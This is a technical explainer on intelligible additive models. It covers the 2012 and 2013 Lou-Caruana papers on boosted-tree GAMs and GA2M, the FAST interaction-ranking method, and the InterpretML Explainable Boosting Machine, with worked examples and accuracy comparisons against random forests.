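# Intelligible additive models and GA2M: the 2012 and 2013 papers by Lou, Caruana and colleagues

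## Additive models and how boosted shallow trees fit them

A generalized additive model (GAM) predicts an outcome by adding up separate contributions, one from each input feature. The statisticians Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani developed GAMs at Stanford in the 1980s, and some 25 years later a group at Cornell University and Microsoft Research began using them for machine learning. *Intelligible Models for Classification and Regression* (Lou, Caruana and Gehrke, 2012) compared the existing ways of fitting GAMs and proposed a new one, using very small decision trees, that was more accurate than the older methods on most of the datasets tested. The same group, joined by the statistician Giles Hooker, added terms for selected pairs of features in *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions* (2013) and reported accuracy almost equal to that of models with no restriction on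 their form.

Both papers start from the tradeoff between intelligibility and accuracy. A linear model, y = β0 + β1x1 + ... + βnxn, is easy to read because each coefficient gives the effect of one feature, but it forces every effect to be a straight line. A random forest combines hundreds of decision trees, each of which can use any features together, and it often predicts much better. But one feature's contribution to its predictions is hard to state because it changes with the values of all the others. A table in the 2012 paper rates the models with plus signs: linear models get three for intelligibility and one for accuracy, additive models get two for each, and "full complexity" models such as tree ensembles get one for intelligibility and three for accuracy. The accuracy ratings summarize experiments, while the intelligibility ratings are the authors' judgment.

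### The model and its curves

The 2013 paper writes a GAM as

g(E[y]) = f1(x1) + f2(x2) + ... + fn(xn)

where E[y] is the expected outcome given the features. Each fj is a shape function, a curve that gives the amount added to the prediction at each value of feature j. Many authors also write a constant β0, the intercept, in front of the sum. The link function g connects the sum to the scale of the outcome. For a numerical outcome g is the identity, so the sum is itself the prediction. For a yes/no outcome the sum is a score in log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), and the logistic function p = 1/(1 + exp(−score)) turns it into a probability. (The 2012 paper calls the link itself logistic. Strictly, the logistic function is the inverse of the link.)

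Hsiao, Kumar and Rathje (2026) give a hypothetical case in *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions*. One feature contributes −0.36, another contributes 0.13, and a term for the pair contributes 0.25. These add up to a score of 0.02, which gives a probability of 50.5%, just enough for a "yes". (The paper mistakenly prints the score with a minus sign.) Anyone can redo the sum and see that the first feature lowered the prediction.

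Lou, Caruana and colleagues call a model intelligible if users can understand the contribution of each individual feature. The relation between a feature and the outcome can take whatever shape the data require, but the definition rules out complex interactions, where the effect of one feature depends on several others.

The 2012 paper's main illustration uses data on the strength of concrete, with 1,030 samples and eight features. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Concrete Compressive Strength* page gives the units as kilograms per cubic metre for the seven ingredients, days for age, and megapascals for strength. In the fitted additive model, the curve for cement is nearly straight, while the curves for water and age bend sharply. Because the model uses the identity link, the height of each curve is also in megapascals, so a reader can see from the age curve how much strength the model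 adds at 7 or 90 days. A linear model would have to assign the same gain to each extra day, whether in the first week or the tenth month. It would fit worse, and Lou and colleagues warn that interpreting its slopes would also be misleading.

Adding 3 to the intercept and subtracting 1 from one curve and 2 from another moves the plots but leaves every prediction the same. To make curves comparable, software therefore usually subtracts each curve's average over the training data from the curve and adds it to the intercept, so that every curve averages zero. A height of zero then means an average contribution, not necessarily the absence of an effect.

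### Trees, bagging and boosting

The 2012 method fits the curves by combining three standard tools. The first is the regression tree, which, on a single feature, cuts the number line into intervals, called leaves, and predicts in each leaf the mean outcome of its training cases. The fitting procedure places the cuts where they most reduce the variance within the leaves. For example, with invented numbers, a two-leaf tree on the age of concrete might cut at 21 days and predict 25 megapascals below the cut and 42 above it. Fang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines*, express the same prediction at x as a weighted sum of the training outcomes, where each of the k training cases in the same leaf as x has weight 1/k and every other case has weight zero.

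Bagging means drawing many random samples from the training data, fitting a tree to each and averaging the results. It helps because changing a few training cases can move a tree's cut, and the average is much steadier than any one tree. A two-leaf tree has one abrupt step, whereas the average of 100 such trees can have up to 100 small steps at slightly different places.

Gradient boosting builds a model as a sum of small trees. It fits one tree, subtracts the tree's predictions from the outcomes, fits the next tree to what is left (the residuals), and so on. No single tree has to be accurate, since later trees correct its errors. Lou and colleagues put bagging inside boosting, so that each boosting step adds the averaged predictions of 100 trees.

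### The 2012 algorithm

In ordinary boosting, each tree can split on any of the features. The 2012 algorithm instead goes through the features in turn and fits each tree on only one. For a numerical outcome, it works as follows.

1. Set every curve f1, ..., fn to zero.
2. Start a round, and go to the first feature.
3. Compute each training case's residual: its outcome minus the sum of all the curves as they now stand.
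4. Fit a bagged ensemble of small trees to these residuals, with the current feature as the only input.
5. Add the ensemble to that feature's curve. Go to the next feature and repeat from step 3.
6. After the last feature, start another round. Stop after M rounds.

The residuals in step 3 are always fresh, so each feature works only on what the others have so far left unexplained.

Lou and colleagues used held-out data to choose the number of rounds M. They split the training set into five parts, trained on four, and watched the error on the fifth until it stopped improving. They did this five times, averaged the five stopping points, and then trained on the whole training set for that many rounds. They chose the size of the trees in a similar way, from 2, 3, 4, 8, 12 and 16 leaves. Trees of 2 to 4 leaves usually worked best. Trees of 16 leaves overfitted easily, even with bagging, because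 each one could fit the noise in the data. Small trees lose little flexibility, because hundreds of rounds can still produce a curve with many bends.

For yes/no outcomes, the model's sum is a score and the outcome is a label, so the algorithm replaces the ordinary residual with a pseudo-residual. For a case with label y (+1 or −1) and current score F, the pseudo-residual is r = 2y/(1 + exp(2yF)). It equals the label when the score is zero. It shrinks towards zero for cases the model gets confidently right and approaches 2 in size for cases it gets confidently wrong, so the mistakes have more influence on the next tree. The value in each leaf is the sum of r over the cases there, divided by the sum of |r|(2 − |r|) over the same cases. The rest of the procedure is the same.

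Statisticians had mostly fitted GAMs in other ways. Splines are smooth curves made from weighted basis functions, with a penalty on wiggliness. In the 2012 experiments, they varied little from sample to sample but tended to underfit, smoothing over abrupt changes such as those produced by a decision threshold. Like boosting, backfitting takes the features in turn, but it discards a feature's old curve and fits a complete new one to the residuals left by the other features' curves. With trees on yes/no outcomes, some backfitting runs diverged or never finished. In the lecture *Explanation & Interpretability*, Caruana (2020) argued that statisticians had been too conservative in fitting these models and had lost both accuracy and intelligibility as a result. The loss of intelligibility is debatable, since Lou and colleagues themselves allowed that the smoother spline plots may look more appealing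 and be easier to interpret.

The Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), in Microsoft's open-source package InterpretML, is a present-day version of the method with several details changed. The 2012 pseudo-code adds each new ensemble at full size, so a feature early in the cycle can be credited with effects that it shares with a later, correlated one. InterpretML's *Explainable Boosting Machine* page instead describes a very low learning rate, in which the program multiplies each tree by a small number before adding it, so that the order of the features does not matter. The reference page for InterpretML's *ExplainableBoostingRegressor* lists a default learning rate of 0.04, with two-leaf trees. Since February 2024, the default has also mixed the fixed cycle with greedy steps.

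Bagging has also changed since the 2012 paper. Bosschieter, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Predictive Models to Understand Risk Factors for Maternal and Fetal Outcomes*, distinguish inner bagging, which averages trees within each step as in 2012, from outer bagging, which trains the whole model several times on random subsamples and averages the finished curves. They used 25 of each. The current defaults are 16 outer bags and no inner ones. With outer bagging, the spread among the finished curves also gives error bars for the plot.

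The theory of boosted shallow trees is less settled than that of backfitting, which usually comes with a guarantee of convergence. Fang and colleagues note that for most forms of gradient boosting, including EBMs, the behaviour as data accumulate is unknown. They proved results for a modified version that keeps a running average of the trees instead of a sum. Under their assumptions, which include a truly additive relationship with no abrupt jumps, its mean squared error shrinks in proportion to p·n^(−2/3) for p features and n cases. The error therefore grows in proportion to the number of features, whereas the data required by methods that fit an unrestricted function grow exponentially with it. The proof does not cover the 2012 algorithm, for which the evidence is experimental.

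### Why thousands of trees make one curve

The training plots for the concrete data run to about 800 rounds. With eight features and 100 trees at each step, that comes to 640,000 trees, far more than a typical random forest contains. The model is readable all the same, because each tree depends on one feature only. Sort the trees by feature, add up those that use age, and the result still depends on nothing but age:

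f_age(x) = (tree 1 at x) + (tree 2 at x) + ... + (last tree at x)

with the bagged trees averaged as before. Each tree is a step function, and a sum of step functions is another step function. If one tree rises by 3 at 20 days and another by 2 at 50 days, the two together are a staircase that stands 3 higher after day 20 and 5 higher after day 50. Once training is over, the program can discard the trees and keep one lookup table per feature. The plot of that table is the model itself, exactly, where the usual explanations of a black box are approximations. A single tree that split first on age and then on water would spoil this, since its contribution would belong to neither curve.

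### One pass by hand

In a simple example, two yes/no features, x1 and x2, are coded 0 and 1, and the four possible cases are equally common. The targets are 0, 2, 4 and 6 for (x1, x2) = (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1). The example uses two-leaf trees without shrinkage or bagging. The first step fits a tree to x1 alone. The mean target is 1 where x1 = 0 and 5 where x1 = 1, so f1 takes those two values. The second step fits a tree on x2 to the residuals. The mean residual is −1 where x2 = 0 and +1 where x2 = 1, and these are the values of f2.

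| Case (x1, x2) | Target | Residual after step on x1 | Residual after step on x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 2 | +1 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 4 | −1 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 6 | +1 | 0 |

One step per feature fits the data exactly. If the four cases were not equally common, the step on x2 could disturb the fit on x1, and the algorithm might need more rounds. After each curve is shifted to average zero, the curve for x1 takes the values −2 and +2, the curve for x2 takes the values −1 and +1, and the intercept is 3.

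If the last target is 10 instead of 6, the step on x1 has heights of 1 and 7, and the step on x2 has heights of −2 and +2.

| Case (x1, x2) | Target | Residual after step on x1 | Residual after step on x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| (0, 1) | 2 | +1 | −1 |
| (1, 0) | 4 | −3 | −1 |
| (1, 1) | 10 | +3 | +1 |

A second round of boosting does not change the model. The residuals are +1 and −1 where x1 = 0, so their mean is zero, and the same is true where x1 = 1 and for each value of x2. Every further tree on one feature would therefore predict zero.

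A better algorithm would not find better curves either. In any additive model, the predictions for (0, 0) and (1, 1) must have the same sum as those for (0, 1) and (1, 0), because both sums use each of the four curve heights once. The first set of targets meets this condition, since 0 + 6 = 2 + 4. The second does not, since 0 + 10 is 4 more than 2 + 4. Least squares spreads that gap evenly over the four cases, one unit each. The residual is therefore +1 where the two features are equal and −1 where they differ, and neither feature alone helps predict which it will be.

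## Finding pairwise interactions, and tests where the answer is known

One-feature trees leave the four-case example with a residual of +1 where the two features are equal and −1 where they differ. This is a pairwise interaction: an effect of two features together that no sum of their separate curves can reproduce. In 2013 Lou and colleagues dealt with such effects by adding two-feature terms to the GAM:

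g(E[y]) = Σ fi(xi) + Σ fij(xi, xj)

The first sum runs over all the features and the second over a selection of pairs. Lou, Caruana and colleagues called this a GA2M, a generalized additive model plus interactions. Each fij is a surface, which a heatmap can show with the two features on the axes and the contribution as colour. In the four-case example, the surface has four cells, with values +1, −1, −1 and +1. Adding these to an intercept of 4 and contributions of −3 or +3 from x1 and −2 or +2 from x2 gives exactly the targets 0, 2, 4 and 10.

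A formula can appear to contain an interaction when it does not. The paper's example is F(x) = log(x1²x3) + x2x3. The logarithm contains a product of x1² and x3, but for positive values it equals 2 log(x1) + log(x3), which is a sum of two curves. Doubling x1 therefore adds 2 log 2, about 1.39, whatever the value of x3. Raising x2 by one adds x3, so x2 and x3 interact, and they are the only pair that does. Without the logarithm, x1 and x3 would also interact, so whether features interact depends on the scale on which their effects are added. For yes/no outcomes that scale is log-odds, and two features that do not interact on it may still interact in their effect on the probability.

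### From all pairs to a short list

With n features there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs. That is 45 for 10 features, 4,950 for 100, and about 12.5 million for the 5,000 features of Gisette, a dataset in the 2013 experiments. A model with a surface for every pair would be slow to fit, prone to overfitting and impossible to read.

Lou and colleagues first describe a procedure that they could not afford to run. It fits the best additive model, computes the residuals, fits a proper surface to them for every remaining pair, and adds the pair that reduces the error most. Then it refits the whole model and searches again, until accuracy stops improving. The practical version saves time at each of these points:

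1. Fit the one-feature curves by boosting, as in 2012, and freeze them.
2. Compute the residuals and rank all pairs on them with a crude, quick test called FAST.
3. Keep the top K pairs, with K set by the available computing power.
4. Boost small trees on these pairs, fitting each tree to what the model so far leaves unexplained.

Ordinary regression trees would not work in step 4. They choose cuts one at a time, each for how much it immediately reduces the error, and after step 1 no cut on a single feature reduces it any further. In the four-case example, a cut on x1 leaves a mean residual of zero on both sides, so the first cut would be random. Lou and colleagues instead try every cut on one feature and, for each, find the best cut on the other feature separately above and below it. They repeat the search with the features swapped and keep the better result. Each tree therefore has three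 cuts and four leaves.

Once the model is complete, each term's weight is the standard deviation of its contribution over the data. Curves and surfaces can be ranked together by weight, so a reader can start with the most important.

### How FAST scores a pair

FAST replaces the full surface with the simplest model that can show an interaction. It makes one cut on each feature, which divides the plane into four quadrants, and predicts the mean residual in each. Let S be the sum of the residuals in a quadrant and m the number of cases there, so that the prediction is S/m. Within that quadrant the squared error changes from ΣR² to

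ΣR² − 2(S/m)S + m(S/m)² = ΣR² − S²/m

The total reduction in squared error, over quadrants a, b, c and d, is therefore

score = Sa²/ma + Sb²/mb + Sc²/mc + Sd²/md

FAST computes this for every combination of cuts and takes the highest value as the pair's strength. The original squared error is the same for all pairs, so the scores are enough to rank them.

Reading through all N cases again for every combination of cuts would be slow. FAST first sorts each feature's values into b bins with roughly equal numbers of cases. One pass over the data then fills a b-by-b table with the sum of the residuals in each cell, and a second table with the counts. Let a be the sum in the quadrant where both features are low, Ti the sum over all cases where the first feature is low, Tj the same for the second feature, and T the sum over all cases. The sums in the other three quadrants follow by subtraction:

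- first feature low, second high: Ti − a
- first feature high, second low: Tj − a
- both high: T − Ti − Tj + a

Ti and Tj come from running totals for each feature (cumulative histograms). The value of a also comes from a running total. Moving the first cut up by one bin adds the cells of the new row that lie below the second cut. The same subtractions give the counts. Each combination of cuts takes a fixed number of operations, so the time per pair is O(N + b²). With 10,000 cases and 8 bins, there are only 49 combinations of cuts to score, and the single pass over the data takes most of the time.

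Suppose the four-case example has ten copies of each case. The 40 residuals are all +1 or −1, so the squared error is 40. The cut falls between 0 and 1 on each feature. The sum a is +10, while Ti, Tj and T are all zero because the one-feature curves have removed everything they can. Subtraction gives sums of −10, −10 and +10 for the other three quadrants. The score is 4 × 10²/10 = 40, so modeling the interaction reduces the squared error from 40 to 0.

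FAST does much worse on an interaction that changes direction several times. In a 4×4 checkerboard of residuals, alternately +1 and −1 with one case per cell, the two features determine every residual, and the squared error is 16. Cuts through the middle give four quadrants that each sum to zero, so they score zero. The best cuts separate a single corner cell and score 1 + 1/3 + 1/3 + 1/9 = 16/9, only one ninth of the error. A far weaker interaction that accounts for just 2 units of error would rank higher if one pair of cuts could capture it. Boosting could fit the checkerboard over many steps, but only if the pair had been selected.

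### The 2013 synthetic tests

Nobody knows which pairs truly interact in real data, so Lou and colleagues tested FAST on data generated from formulas. They scored its ranking of pairs by average precision. At each true pair in the ranking, they calculated the share of pairs up to and including that one that were true, then averaged these shares. A perfect ranking scores 1. If the three true pairs in a problem are ranked 1, 2 and 4, the average precision is (1 + 1 + 0.75)/3, or about 0.92.

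One experiment used randomly generated functions, with 25 terms on 10 features or 1,000 terms on 100 features. Many of the terms involved three or more features. The number of rows ranged from 100 to a million and the number of bins from 2 to 256, with 100 trials at each setting. About 8 bins worked best. With fewer bins, FAST missed some kinds of interaction, and with more it was more likely to mistake noise for a weak interaction, but the losses were slight in both cases.

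The number of rows mattered more. With 10 features and a million rows, FAST usually ranked every true pair above every false one. With 100 features, it needed about a million rows to score above 0.7, and it did poorly when there were fewer rows than pairs. (Gisette has 6,000 rows for its 12.5 million pairs.) A random ranking scores roughly the share of pairs that are true. The paper's rule for the size of the terms implies that this share is about 58% in the 10-feature problems and about 26% in the 100-feature ones, so a score of 0.7 is well above chance with 100 features but would be only modestly above it with 10.

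A second test compared FAST with older methods on one fixed function of ten variables:

F(x) = π^(x1x2) √(2x3) − arcsin(x4) + log(x3 + x5) − (x9/x10) √(x7/x8) − x2x7

Eleven of the 45 pairs interact, and x6 has no effect. The most thorough competing method was Grove, which trains one model that is allowed to combine a given pair of features and another that isn't, then compares their errors. ANOVA fits an additive model with every pair included and tests each pair's significance. GUIDE also divides the plane into four quadrants, but it always cuts at the medians and counts only the signs of the residuals.

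With 10,000 points, Grove and ANOVA ranked all eleven true pairs above every false pair. FAST's top ten pairs were all true, and the remaining methods were clearly less accurate. FAST ranked the eleventh true pair, (x8, x10), below a false pair, (x1, x7), whose residual heatmap showed a similarly strong signal. The missed pair was a marginal case, since the earlier work on Grove had not counted any pair with x8 as an interaction with only 5,000 points.

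FAST took about 10 seconds, including fitting the additive model, and the ranking itself took less than one second. Grove took almost a week, roughly 50,000 times as long. The speedup easily justifies losing one borderline pair, although this result comes from a single function with mostly smooth terms and independent features.

### Correlated features and false pairs

Correlation between variables makes the search harder. If x6 closely follows x1, and x1 interacts with x2, then x6 will appear to interact with x2 as well. Any method that examines pairs in isolation has this problem. Lou and colleagues reran the ten-variable function with correlations of 0.5 and 0.95 between x1 and x6, and passed FAST's top 20 pairs to the boosting stage. The false pair (x2, x6) could get onto the list, but its weight fell quickly during boosting because the true pair (x1, x2) explained the same residuals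 better. They concluded that false pairs do little harm, since they can be identified from the final weights. However, this correction works only if the true pair is also on the list, and 20 of the 45 possible pairs is a generous list.

*Using Model-Based Trees with Boosting to Fit Low-Order Functional ANOVA Models* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) introduced a rival to the EBM, now called GAMI-Lin-T, developed by a group at the bank Wells Fargo. It scores each pair with a small tree that has flexible curves in its leaves, and alternates several times between fitting the one-feature curves, choosing pairs and fitting the surfaces. *Interpretable Machine Learning based on Functional ANOVA Framework* (Hu, Nair and colleagues, 2023) used simulations to compare GAMI-Lin-T with the EBM and with XGBoost, a widely used full-complexity boosting program. The simulated data had 30 features, of which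 ten mattered. The figures below are mean squared errors on test data for three of the simulated functions, with 50,000 rows divided between training, validation and testing. The noise alone contributes 0.25, so no model can be expected to do better.

| Interactions in the function | EBM, no correlation | GAMI-Lin-T, no correlation | EBM, correlation 0.5 | GAMI-Lin-T, correlation 0.5 | XGBoost, correlation 0.5 |
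|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 simple products | 0.320 | 0.307 | 0.891 | 0.318 | 0.658 |
| Eight pairs of mixed shapes | 0.293 | 0.269 | 0.413 | 0.275 | 0.456 |
| Four pairs, two with sine waves | 0.321 | 0.278 | 0.505 | 0.286 | 0.476 |

The EBM is only a little worse than GAMI-Lin-T without correlation but falls well behind with it, for different reasons in each row. On the function with sine waves, FAST missed both sine pairs, one of which, sin(πx5) sin(πx6), is a smooth version of the checkerboard. On the function with eight pairs, it missed two of the weaker ones because false pairs that resembled the six stronger ones took their places on a list of ten. GAMI-Lin-T recovered both in its second round of selection, because it had already fitted the strong pairs and the false ones no longer improved the fit.

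Freezing the one-feature curves is the more likely cause of the poor result in the first row. FAST cannot be the cause, since the EBM found all 45 pairs. When x1 and x2 rise and fall together, their product behaves much like a square, x1². The curves fitted in the first stage therefore absorb part of the interaction, and if they are never refitted, that part cannot move to the pair terms. Hu and colleagues found that alternating between the stages mattered most when features were correlated. They were testing their own method on functions they had chosen, but the mechanism does not depend on those functions.

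The number of pairs kept, K, also matters. In *Beyond Interaction Scores*, Gao and Sun (2026) used the error on held-out data to choose how many of FAST's pairs to keep, up to 20. One of their designs had 50 features, 20,000 rows and three true pairs among 1,225. In every run, this procedure kept the maximum of 20 pairs, which included all three true pairs and 17 false ones. On ten benchmark functions with 30 features, about half of the selected pairs were false. When the data contained no interactions, the procedure still selected some pairs in 30% of runs, and in 60% when features were correlated.

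The ranking worked here, but the cutoff failed. In 83% of the false pairs, one feature had an effect of its own, and the pair's surface fitted curvature that the feature's curve had missed. This lowers the prediction error, so a test based on prediction error accepts the pair. Such a pair is harmless or even useful for prediction, but it misleads anyone who reads each heatmap as evidence that two features act together. Gao and Sun's own method, which keeps a pair only if a second model trained on separate data reproduces the pattern, returned almost no false pairs on the same design. On the benchmark functions, however, it found 62% of the true pairs, compared with 90% for FAST.

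Synthetic tests also have limits. The formula determines which pairs are true but not whether they matter, so a method can be penalized for missing pairs that no analyst would care about. Gao and Sun calculated that 40 of the 104 true pairs in the benchmark functions had a strength below 2% of the function's standard deviation, and that two of these had no interaction at all over the range of the data. The simulated features are also tidier than most real ones, with smooth distributions and no rare categories.

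Hu and colleagues compared FAST with GAMI-Lin-T on a million mortgage records. FAST did not select the interaction between the unemployment rate and the borrower's credit score, which GAMI-Lin-T ranked among its top four. It selected several pairs involving a late-delinquency flag that applied to only 0.2% of the records. Hu and colleagues accepted that the most important of these was a real interaction, but doubted that it should rank so high. The two models predicted almost equally well, so comparing their accuracy could not show which list was better, and there was no known formula for the data to check the lists against.

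Good results on pairs also don't show how often pairs are enough, because that depends on how common interactions among three or more features are in real data. If three features each take the values −1 and +1 in all combinations equally often, and the outcome is their product, then every pair has a mean residual of zero in every quadrant. FAST gives all three pairs a score of zero, and no GA2M could represent the effect anyway.

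### What the EBM kept and changed

The EBM first appeared in *InterpretML* (2019) as a fast implementation of GA2M, written in C++ and Python. It keeps GA2M's two stages and its three-cut trees for pairs. *Explainable Boosting Machines with Sparsity* (2023) points out that it also keeps a curve for every feature, even useless ones, because the boosting cycle visits them all. FAST is still the package's standard way to choose pairs, and users can also run it separately with a function documented on InterpretML's *measure_interactions* page.

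Much of the rest has changed, according to the release notes collected in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of interpret*. Early versions included no pairs unless the user asked for them, but in January 2021 the default became ten. In February 2024 FAST began using second derivatives of the loss (hessians), which measure how sharply the loss curves at each case, to select pairs better. Since November 2022 users have been able to add terms with three or more features, but they must name these terms because FAST does not search for them. In March 2025 the number of outer bags fell from 16 to 14.

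InterpretML's default number of pairs rose again in June 2025. Its *Hyperparameters* page now gives three pairs per feature for classification and five for regression, so a regression on 100 features produces 500 heatmaps. With 11 features or fewer, the regression default includes every possible pair and FAST excludes nothing. This is true of the concrete data, which has eight features and 28 pairs. According to the same page, regression accuracy tends to be best with 25 to 50 pairs per feature, though this is usually too many to interpret. The page suggests starting with more pairs than one wants and dropping the least important. The default number of bins is now 1,024 for single features and 64 for pairs, so the curves are finer and the surfaces coarser than in 2013, when Lou and colleagues used 256 bins for both.

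Caruana has since helped develop a possible replacement for FAST. In *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models*, Jia, Singh and colleagues (2026) fitted TabPFN, a large neural network pretrained on synthetic tables, to each of 79 small datasets. They extracted the pairs and triples of features that its predictions relied on most, and used these as terms in an EBM. Among nine ways of choosing the terms, theirs had an average rank of 3.5 for absolute error on the regression datasets, against 4.6 for FAST. It was also more stable when the researchers reduced the data from 500 rows to between 200 and 400, keeping 75% to 88% of the eight interactions it had originally chosen, while FAST kept 55% to 60%. The advantage in accuracy was clearest for models with only a few interactions. All the datasets had fewer than ten features, so an EBM with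 the current regression default could have included every pair.

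## Accuracy on real datasets, from 2012 to 2026

Real data are needed to show how often curves for single features are enough, and how much accuracy pairs of features add when they are not. In 2012 Lou and colleagues compared methods on eleven real datasets, five with numerical outcomes and six with yes/no outcomes, each with at least 1,000 rows and fewer than 100 features. They used five-fold cross-validation, training each method on four fifths of the data and testing it on the remaining fifth, then repeating this until every row had been used for testing once.

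Lou and colleagues measured the root mean squared error (RMSE) for numerical outcomes and the percentage of wrong labels for yes/no outcomes. Because the datasets have different units, Lou and colleagues divided each method's error by that of a spline GAM on the same dataset before averaging. A normalized error below 1 means a lower error than the spline GAM's.

| Model | Regression (5 datasets) | Classification (6 datasets) | Mean |
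|---|---|---|---|
| Linear or logistic regression | 1.68 | 1.22 | 1.45 |
| Spline GAM | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Best tree GAM | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Random forest | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.84 |

Lou and colleagues chose the tree GAM's tree size on validation data, so its accuracy was not inflated by picking the best of many variants on the test results. On average, its accuracy was much closer to the random forest's than to that of the linear models, which surprised them.

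These averages depend heavily on a few datasets. The linear model averaged 1.68 mostly because its error was 1.8 times that of the splines on Concrete and 3.5 times on CompAct, which describes the activity of multi-user computers. On the other three regression datasets, its error was at most about 4% higher, so fitting curves improved accuracy only slightly.

The comparison with random forests varies just as much. On Concrete, the tree GAM had an RMSE of 4.89 megapascals, against 4.98 for the forest. On Letter, its error rate was 17.2%, against 6.2% for the forest. The task in Letter is to predict whether a printed letter is in the first or second half of the alphabet from 16 measurements of its image. The letters A to M have no common shape, so what one measurement implies probably depends on several others. Without Letter, the classification averages would be about 0.93 for the tree GAM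 and 0.89 for the forest, a gap less than a third as large as the one with Letter included.

Insurance, one of the other datasets, was of little use for comparing the models. Only 5.97% of its cases are positive, so a model that always answers "no" is wrong 5.97% of the time. The forest's error rate was 5.97% and the tree GAM's was 5.95%.

On the regression datasets, Lou and colleagues also tested Additive Groves, a tree ensemble that is more elaborate than a random forest and can combine any features. Its RMSE on Concrete was 4.25, well below those of the random forest and the GAM.

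### Why small trees beat splines

To explain the differences among the GAMs, Lou and colleagues split the error into parts:

expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is the error that remains after averaging the predictions of many models, each trained on a different sample. It is high when a method is not flexible enough to fit the pattern in the data. Variance is how much the individual models' predictions differ from that average, and it is high when a method fits the random details of its training sample. The third source of error is noise in the data, which no model can remove.

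For each regression dataset, they set aside 20% of the rows for testing and drew ten training samples from the rest, each containing 64% of the full dataset. They trained every method on each sample. The squared distance between the average prediction and the observed outcome gave the bias, and the scatter of the ten predictions gave the variance. (Measured in this way, the bias also includes the noise, but the noise is the same for every method.)

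Splines had high bias on some datasets because they underfit, and large trees had high variance because they overfit. Small trees had lower bias than splines and only slightly more variance, so their total error was lower. On CompAct, the RMSE was 2.81 for splines, 2.68 for boosted two-leaf trees and 7.07 for boosted 16-leaf trees. Bagging lowered the RMSE to 2.59 for the two-leaf trees and 4.16 for the 16-leaf trees.

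### Adding pairs in 2013

Lou and colleagues expected in 2012 that a few well-chosen interaction terms would bring GAMs closer to full-complexity models. The 2013 study tested this on ten real datasets, six of them from the earlier study. Lou and colleagues trained on 80% of the data and tested on 20%, and this time divided each error by that of the tree GAM. GA2M averaged 0.84 on regression and 0.81 on classification, against 0.83 and 0.79 for random forests. (The forest's mean of 0.84 in 2012 is not comparable with these figures, because the reference then was the spline GAM.)

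The table gives RMSE for the first five datasets and the percentage of errors for the others.

| Dataset | Rows | Pairs in the GA2M | GAM | GA2M | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delta | 7,192 | all 10 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| CompAct | 8,192 | all 210 | 2.74 | 2.53 | 2.45 |
| Pole | 15,000 | 1,000 of 1,128 | 21.62 | 10.59 | 11.38 |
| CalHousing | 20,640 | all 28 | 5.76 | 5.00 | 4.90 |
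| MSLR10k | 1,200,192 | 1,000 of 9,180 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Spambase | 4,601 | 1,000 of 1,596 | 5.09 | 4.78 | 4.76 |
| Gisette | 6,000 | 1,000 of 12.5 million | 3.95 | 2.91 | 3.25 |
| Magic | 19,020 | all 45 | 14.85 | 13.88 | 12.45 |
| Letter | 20,000 | all 120 | 17.84 | 8.62 | 6.16 |
| Physics | 50,000 | 1,000 of 3,003 | 28.83 | 28.20 | 28.48 |

GA2M beat the random forest on Pole, Gisette and Physics and lost on the other seven datasets, usually by a small margin. The clear losses were on Magic and Letter. Adding pairwise interactions halved the GAM's error on Letter, but GA2M still made 40% more errors than the forest. The GA2M models for Magic and Letter already contained every possible pair, so a better search for pairs could not have helped. The remaining gap must come from interactions among three or more features, or from the way boosting fitted the surfaces.

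On average, GA2M is therefore about as accurate as random forests, although Pole, a telecommunications dataset, strongly affects the averages. Without Pole, the regression averages would be about 0.93 for GA2M and 0.91 for the forest. The two models would still be close, but GA2M's gain over a plain GAM would be less than half as large.

The 2013 paper's abstract compares GA2M with "the best full-complexity models", but random forests were the only such models in the experiment. In the 2012 paper, Additive Groves had a lower RMSE than random forests on CompAct, 2.23 against 2.45. Neither paper included boosted trees with no limit on interactions.

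The number of pairs is a more serious problem for the claim that the models are readable. The abstract describes GA2M as having "a small number of pairwise interaction terms", but five of the models used every pair and the other five used 1,000. Lou and colleagues explained that finding the best number would have taken a lot of computation and that extra pairs did little harm to accuracy. That is reasonable for a study of accuracy, but nobody can study 1,000 heatmaps, and the experiment did not show how much of the accuracy gain would remain with ten pairs. InterpretML's later advice suggests that a handful of pairs is often too few.

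It is also unclear how much of the gain was due to FAST. On the five larger problems, Lou and colleagues compared it with 1,000 pairs picked at random and with two rules that paired the features with the most important curves. On Pole, random pairs gave an RMSE of 11.37, about the same as the forest and not much worse than FAST's 10.59, probably because 1,000 pairs were 89% of those available and a random choice missed few of the important ones. On MSLR10k, a dataset of web search results, random pairs matched FAST to two decimal places, even though they were only 11% of the total.

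Gisette is a better test, since 1,000 random pairs out of 12.5 million would contain almost none of the best. The error rate there was 2.91% with FAST and 3.53% with random pairs. However, pairing the most important features gave 3.08%, which differs from FAST by only about two cases on a test set of 1,200 rows. Physics gives the clearest result in FAST's favour. Random pairs left the GAM's error almost unchanged (28.82% against 28.83%), the two rules reached 28.74% and 28.76%, and FAST reached 28.20%.

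Lou and colleagues suggested that GA2M can match a forest because functions of many features are hard to estimate from limited data. Restricting the model to pairs of features adds bias but may reduce variance by more. They did not repeat the bias-variance analysis to check this, and the results fit it only loosely. GA2M was more accurate on Gisette, which has nearly as many features as rows, and the forest was more accurate on Letter, which has 16 features and 20,000 rows. But GA2M was also more accurate on Physics, which has more rows than Letter.

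If the explanation is right, the advantage should shrink as datasets grow, or when someone finds a way to reduce the variance of a full-complexity model without restricting its form.

### The TabArena leaderboard

Tabular foundation models such as TabPFN can use what they have learned from other tables to make up for a shortage of rows in a new dataset. They are pretrained mostly on synthetic tables. Given the labeled rows of a new dataset, they then predict the unlabeled ones without further training.

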